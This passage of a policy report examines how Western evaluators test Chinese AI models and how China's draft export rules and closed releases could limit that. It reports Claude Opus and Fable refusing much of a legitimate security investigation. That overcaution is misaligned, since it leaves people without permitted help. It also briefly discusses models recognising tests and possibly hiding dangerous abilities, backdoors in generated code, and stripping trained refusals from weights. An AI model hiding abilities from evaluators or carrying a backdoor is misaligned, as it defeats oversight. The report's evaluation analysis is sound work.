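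ByteDance is the larger blind spot. Its chatbot has about 380 million monthly users, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), an article by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI risk. Just Security, an online journal on national security law, counts five CAISI reports since January 2025, all on Chinese open-weight models. None of CAISI's four broad evaluations covers a ByteDance model. Outside evidence on ByteDance's models includes Epoch AI's estimate of the computation behind Doubao-pro and the study by Ablove and colleagues of the filters in the Doubao web app. Neither measures how capable the models are or how they respond to a jailbreak.

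The American government's published assessments of Chinese AI are therefore based on companies that release their models' weights. If ByteDance were well ahead of these companies, CAISI would be overstating how far China lags. The limited evidence available suggests that closed Chinese models in general are not well ahead of open-weight ones. On Epoch's index, Moonshot's open-weight K2.6 scored slightly above Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max preview, and an open-weight model ranked highest among Chinese models on Artificial Analysis's index in November. But both indices draw heavily on public benchmarks. CAISI found Chinese models much weaker on its private tests than on public ones, and the indices don't show whether a closed model would do better on private tests.

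### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The draft matters to evaluators because it treats weights and API access differently.

Developers would need a licence to export the core technology of the largest models. ChinaTalk lists what that includes: the weights, important intermediate versions saved during training, source code, the model's design, and methods for making training and use more efficient. A model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three thresholds:

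- training that took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- "global leading capability", which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations

In October, no released Chinese model seemed to have reached the first threshold, but four had reached the second: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. No DeepSeek or Z.ai model had reached the second threshold, though ChinaTalk expects their next large models to.

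The third threshold is the vaguest. The ranking can come from Chinese or foreign testing organisations or from large industrial platforms, and can concern overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. Western groups such as Artificial Analysis could therefore bring a model under Chinese export control by ranking it highly, perhaps on safety alone. Developers that want to release weights without a licence would have a small reason to avoid being ranked.

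Accounts of the draft differ on whether the rule depends on a model's training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says the rule would apply to models that were trained on "important data" and also have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. ChinaTalk describes the thresholds without the data condition. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. If Bloomberg's wording is right, a developer might escape the rule by showing that its training text contained no such data.

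What an evaluator could still reach would depend on the route:

| Route to a covered model from abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| Weights released as open source in future | Licence, with simplified or automatic approval |
| A copy on foreign computers that the Chinese developer owns | Counts as an export; may qualify for an automatic licence |
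| A copy on another company's foreign computers | Counts as an export |
| API, website or app | Outside the controls |

Under the exemption for public technology, evaluators could go on testing K3, GLM-5.2 and every other model they have downloaded. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption also gives developers a reason to hurry large releases out before the rule takes effect.

The draft is unclear about new releases. The ministry promises simplified licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. If approval is automatic, the rule would add little but paperwork. But the ministry could later refuse licences it had been granting automatically, while a developer that keeps its weights at home and sells access needs no licence. Selling access is the easiest arrangement under the draft,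 and Alibaba chose it for Qwen4-Max. There is no evidence that the draft caused that choice, and Alibaba had kept Max models closed before.

The draft export rule would also affect testing before a release. A Chinese developer that gave UK AISI an early copy of its weights would apparently be exporting them, since they would not yet be public. The draft would not prevent the developer from instead offering the institute an API without filters, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for CAISI.

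However, the Chinese government may come to control API access. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had held talks with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such a limit would affect the models that foreigners can test only through an API.

Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and two days later Ding and Anderson still described it as a proposal. One part has applied since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including deals already under way. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may be meant to cover the open release of weights.

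## What would be lost if the releases stopped

If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept their next flagship models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, Western evaluators would still have every model they had already downloaded. They could test newer models only through an API, which would be enough for only some of their work.

Either the companies or Beijing could stop the releases. In 2026, China's Commerce Ministry discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and the options included barring public releases, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

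Several Western authors argue that open weights help outsiders understand AI. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can examine them, while only the developer's staff can see the workings of a closed one. American technology companies wrote in a letter described in CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute* that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites research arguing that openness exposes flaws sooner and makes evaluations more credible, because many people can review them.

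These arguments apply to open weights from any country. For Chinese models, the effect of closure would depend on the kind of evidence:

| Evidence | Effect of having only an API | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General capability scores | Preserves | Any customer can run public benchmarks |
| Secret tests | Weakens | The developer receives every question |
| Maximum capability with filters off | Ends, unless the developer cooperates | The filters run on the developer's servers |
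| Built-in safeguards | Weakens | A refusal may come from the model or from a filter |
| Trained-in censorship | Weakens | The same confusion, and the developer may hide the model's reasoning |
| Internal study | Ends | The API returns text, not internal states |
| Model size and training compute | Weakens | Outsiders must take the developer's word for the size |
| Spread of use | Weakens | Nobody can count downloads or derivatives, but resellers still publish traffic figures |
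| Repeating a test years later | Ends | The developer can change or withdraw the model |

### Capability scores

If the releases stopped, evaluators would still have scores on public benchmarks. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba kept closed, was for a time the highest-scoring Chinese language model on Artificial Analysis's index. Anyone who looked only at downloadable models would have missed it. Testers who use an API also don't have to pay to rent servers for a model with trillions of parameters.

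Secret tests would be harder to maintain. Evaluators could write new questions for each Chinese release and treat them as public afterwards. But to compare the new model with older ones, they would have to run the new questions on those too, and the developers of closed models may have withdrawn some of them. A centre with CAISI's budget of $10 million a year would struggle to do this for every release.

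If Chinese developers stopped releasing weights and evaluators responded by dropping their private tests, China's lag could look a few months shorter than it is. GLM-5.2, for example, looked more than two months closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's index than on CAISI's mix of public and private tests.

### Filters, refusals and censorship

Evaluators who use an API may end up measuring the developer's filter instead of the model. Brookings describes how such filters affected Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI models in July 2026. Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the analysis because their safeguards didn't distinguish studying an attack from launching one. Hugging Face finished the work with a compressed version of GLM-5.2.

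Someone who tested hacking skill through a filtered API would meet refusals and might record them as failures, so the score would only be a minimum estimate of the model's ability. It would be a poor guide to what the developer's staff, or a government agency with an unfiltered copy, could do with the model.

Evaluators could still test safeguards through an API to see what a customer can get from the model. Customers are the only outside users of a closed model unless someone steals the weights, so losing the ability to test safeguards on the weights themselves would matter less than it seems.

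Researchers could still count refusals and false answers about Chinese politics, because that only requires asking questions. But they would learn much less about how developers make chatbots avoid a subject, and could no longer reliably tell whether the cause was the model's training or a separate filter. Researchers used downloaded weights to show that R1 censors itself even without DeepSeek's servers, and they drew hidden facts out of Qwen3 by training it on unrelated examples.

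### Inside the model

Researchers could no longer study the internals of new Chinese models, though they could keep using Qwen3 and R1 to test ways of detecting dishonest answers. Colville (2026) reports in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* that scientists in Berkeley and at Google DeepMind consider Chinese models ideal for such work. The old models would become less useful as developers changed how they design and train new ones. A method that finds the signal for censorship in R1 may not work on a model built three years later.

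Some doubt that weights tell outsiders enough even now. James Landay of Stanford University, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Open-weight models aren't enough*, says that open weights let people run a model, but that trusting and improving it takes open source. He thinks both American and Chinese laboratories fall far short of open source.

Commenting on a post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, the software developer and AI writer Simon Willison argues that because Alibaba doesn't publish its training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that Qwen would add backdoors to the code it writes. Released weights don't guarantee that a model has no backdoor, but they let evaluators search for one with millions of test prompts that the developer never sees, and look for its traces in the model's internal states. Evaluators would lose both methods if the releases stopped.

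Outsiders would also have to accept the developer's account of a model's size. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba put Qwen3.8-Max on sale on 3 August 2026 and said it had 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. The company promised to release the weights the following week, which would let outsiders check those figures, as they cannot do for a closed model. Any error in the claimed size would carry over in full into estimates of training compute, which already depend on the developer's figure for the amount of training text.

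### Spread and repeatability

Alibaba's Qwen models have more than 113,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to American Action Forum's *Rethinking the open source AI debate*. A closed model would have no such derivatives and no downloads to count.

Traffic through resellers would remain visible. Zhang reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash was the most-used model on the reseller OpenRouter in early August, with 7.22 trillion tokens in a week, and that Chinese companies had made eight of the top ten. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain* puts the Chinese share of the tokens that American companies bought there at 45% on 7 July. But OpenRouter is one marketplace, popular with developers who like to switch models, and its figures give little information about companies that buy directly from a developer or run their own copies.

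*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts how often scientific papers mention each model, a method that would also work for closed models. An AI agent sorted the models by country and openness, and the researchers checked its work. The counts measure use in science better than use in business, because scientific authors name their tools and businesses usually don't.

American hosts run Chinese models in American data centres, where the Chinese developers can't see how they are used, as bturtel points out in *Flooding the AI Frontier*. If the releases stopped and the same customers moved to the developers' own APIs, the companies would know exactly how much foreigners used their models and for what, while Western observers would know only what the companies chose to publish.

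Losing the ability to retest older models would take longest to notice. CAISI could compare the censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking with that in DeepSeek's older R1-0528 because it could run both on its enlarged set of questions. Anyone who keeps the weights can still run both models in 2030. If DeepSeek had offered R1-0528 only through an API and then retired it, CAISI would have had only the old scores.

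### What an API operator controls

The operator of an API can change the model behind it. Developers often label new versions, but smaller changes may carry no label. In August 2026 Willison (2026) quoted a score for "DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813", apparently a revision of the model that CAISI had tested in April. A tester with the weights can keep both versions and measure the difference, while an API customer can compare them only as long as the operator keeps the old version running.

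The operator can also refuse customers, as American companies already do with Chinese users. OpenAI does not directly allow them, and Anthropic has estimated that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting them off, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* notes that Anthropic cut international access to its Fable 5 model in June 2026, a day before Z.ai released a large open-weight model.

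A Chinese company, or the Commerce Ministry, could treat Western evaluators the same way. Evaluators might get around a ban by buying through a reseller, but the reseller would still depend on the company's servers.

A Chinese operator that accepts evaluators could probably still recognise a government institute from the details of its requests, as Anthropic says it identified Chinese companies. It could then give the institute a more cautious or more capable model than other customers get. Nobody has publicly shown a Chinese developer doing this. Evaluators could catch crude attempts by sending the same questions from unconnected accounts and comparing the answers, though doing this with secret questions would expose them twice.

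The model may also recognise a test, as Kimi K3 did in the transcripts that Agarwal read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists as a priority evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide dangerous abilities. Researchers who have the weights can read the reasoning in full, look for an internal signal that accompanies the model's suspicion, and try to suppress that signal to see whether the behaviour changes, though having the weights does not stop the model from recognising the test. If they have only an API that encrypts the reasoning, they see only the final answers.

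### Agreements with American developers

Evaluators can get good evidence without published weights. CAISI has tested closed American models thoroughly without ever holding their weights, though it had the developers' cooperation.

The first agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action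 Plan.

Under these agreements, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and testing can take place in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

All five companies are American or belong to American groups. No comparable agreement with a Chinese developer is publicly known, and CAISI's announcements mention none. For Chinese models, published weights do part of the same job:

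| What evaluators get | Agreement with an American developer | Published Chinese weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Yes | No |
| Tests without the operator's filters | Often | Always |
| Secret questions kept from the developer | Depends on the arrangement | Yes |
| Help from the developer's engineers | Possible | Not normally |
| Removal of trained refusals | If the developer agrees | Yes, by the evaluator |
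| Checks by independent researchers | Not under the agreement | Yes |
| Access that the developer can withdraw | Yes | Not for files already downloaded |

The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither decision affected UK AISI's access to models such as GLM-5.2, because it can download their weights.

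Releasing weights also seems to make evaluation results more likely to reach the public. All the CAISI reports that Just Security counted are on Chinese open-weight models, although the centre has also evaluated many American models. One likely reason is that CAISI doesn't need a company's consent to publish what it finds in a downloaded model. Even so, AP reports that Congress began asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Independent researchers could keep publishing their own work on Chinese weights in the meantime, but they have no such access to the unfiltered American models.

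### Released models and the companies' best ones

Evaluators can examine only the weights that companies choose to publish, so an end to the releases would matter less if Chinese companies were already keeping their best models private.

The delay between selling a model and publishing its weights is short. It was eleven days for Kimi K3 and about two weeks for GLM-5.3, and Alibaba promised Qwen3.8-Max's weights a week after opening its API. The American frontier rose by nearly 60 points a month on CAISI's scale between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a Chinese developer's internal work advanced at the same pace, it would gain about 20 points in eleven days and just under 30 in two weeks. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points either way, so these delays barely affect a measurement of the gap with the American frontier.

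But these delays don't include the time between the end of training and the first sale, which outsiders rarely know. The Commerce Ministry's talks reportedly covered unreleased models, which suggests that officials thought those models worth controlling but doesn't show how good they were. Tencent and Moonshot also removed hacking skills from models before publishing them, so their engineers had probably seen versions that were better at hacking than the ones the public got.

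Developers never release the weights of some models. Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean site DigitalToday, notes that Alibaba kept its first trillion-parameter model closed after launching it in September 2025. It later withheld the weights of Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.7-Max while publishing smaller Qwen3.6 models. In August 2026, Webster noted that the company had resumed publishing its Max models with Qwen3.8. Alibaba's best downloadable model has therefore not always been its strongest.

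There is no public measurement of how far released Chinese models trail internal ones. The available evidence suggests a gap of a week or two when a company publishes its flagship, but the gap is unknown when it doesn't. API access is little better, since evaluators still see only what the company has decided to offer. It does help when a company sells a model without publishing its weights, as with Qwen3.7-Max.

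The releases would also probably not stop entirely. ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that Chinese developers were turning to closed models because they needed revenue, but expected them to keep publishing smaller open ones, which help them win customers abroad. Webster thinks Alibaba closed its best Qwen3.6 model for business reasons. As a large cloud company, it has the computers to serve users and other services to sell them. Start-ups gain more from the attention a release brings, and a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve everyone themselves. Technicians at Moonshot told The Strategist's writer in May that the research team favoured open releases, while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models.

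Evaluators can learn a good deal from smaller releases. Willison reported in August that Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point behind GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many parameters. Researchers could study censorship, refusals and internal states more cheaply in the smaller model than in a flagship. The small model may be a poor stand-in for a flagship on the hardest tasks, since the index draws mainly on public benchmarks. A small model is least informative about the upper limit of what its developer can build, which is what governments most want to know.

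### Substitutes

A cloud company that both sides trust could host a closed Chinese model and promise evaluators not to keep their questions. Similarly, ChinaTalk notes that as late as 2024 Microsoft said it could still offer OpenAI's models to business customers in China, where OpenAI does not sell directly. Moonshot and Alibaba already seek a share of the revenue from outside hosts, according to Webster, so the commercial contacts exist. But a private arrangement would need the developer's consent, and under China's draft export rules a copy of a covered model on a foreign company's computers would count as an export. The arrangement would let evaluators test models in secret again, and possibly without filters, but they could study a model's internal workings only if the host let them read its internal states.

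Company papers can supply facts that the weights lack, such as the amount of training text and the number of GPU hours. They are least reliable on capability, as when DeepSeek's claims for V4 Pro differed from CAISI's results. Companies can also choose not to publish a paper, as Alibaba did when it launched Qwen4-Max.

Chinese evaluators could test closed models from inside the country, perhaps with more help from the developers than foreigners would get. Their published results are not always flattering, as FlagEval's findings on DeepSeek's 2025 models showed. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have begun building a safety benchmark, an effort that addresses problems such as data leaks and invented answers.

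Chinese evaluators would be an unlikely source of information on political censorship, which their own government requires. Foreigners could check Chinese evaluators' results on a closed model only through its public API. FlagEval and CAISI reported very different jailbreak rates for R1-0528, and anyone can investigate why by rerunning both groups' methods on the same weights, as far as the groups have published those methods.

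The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel would let one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, but it would give neither a model to examine. If the talks ever led to testing of each other's models, evaluators could see unreleased systems, which they have never been able to do through published weights. Each government would have to let the other's experts near technology that both now treat as a national asset.
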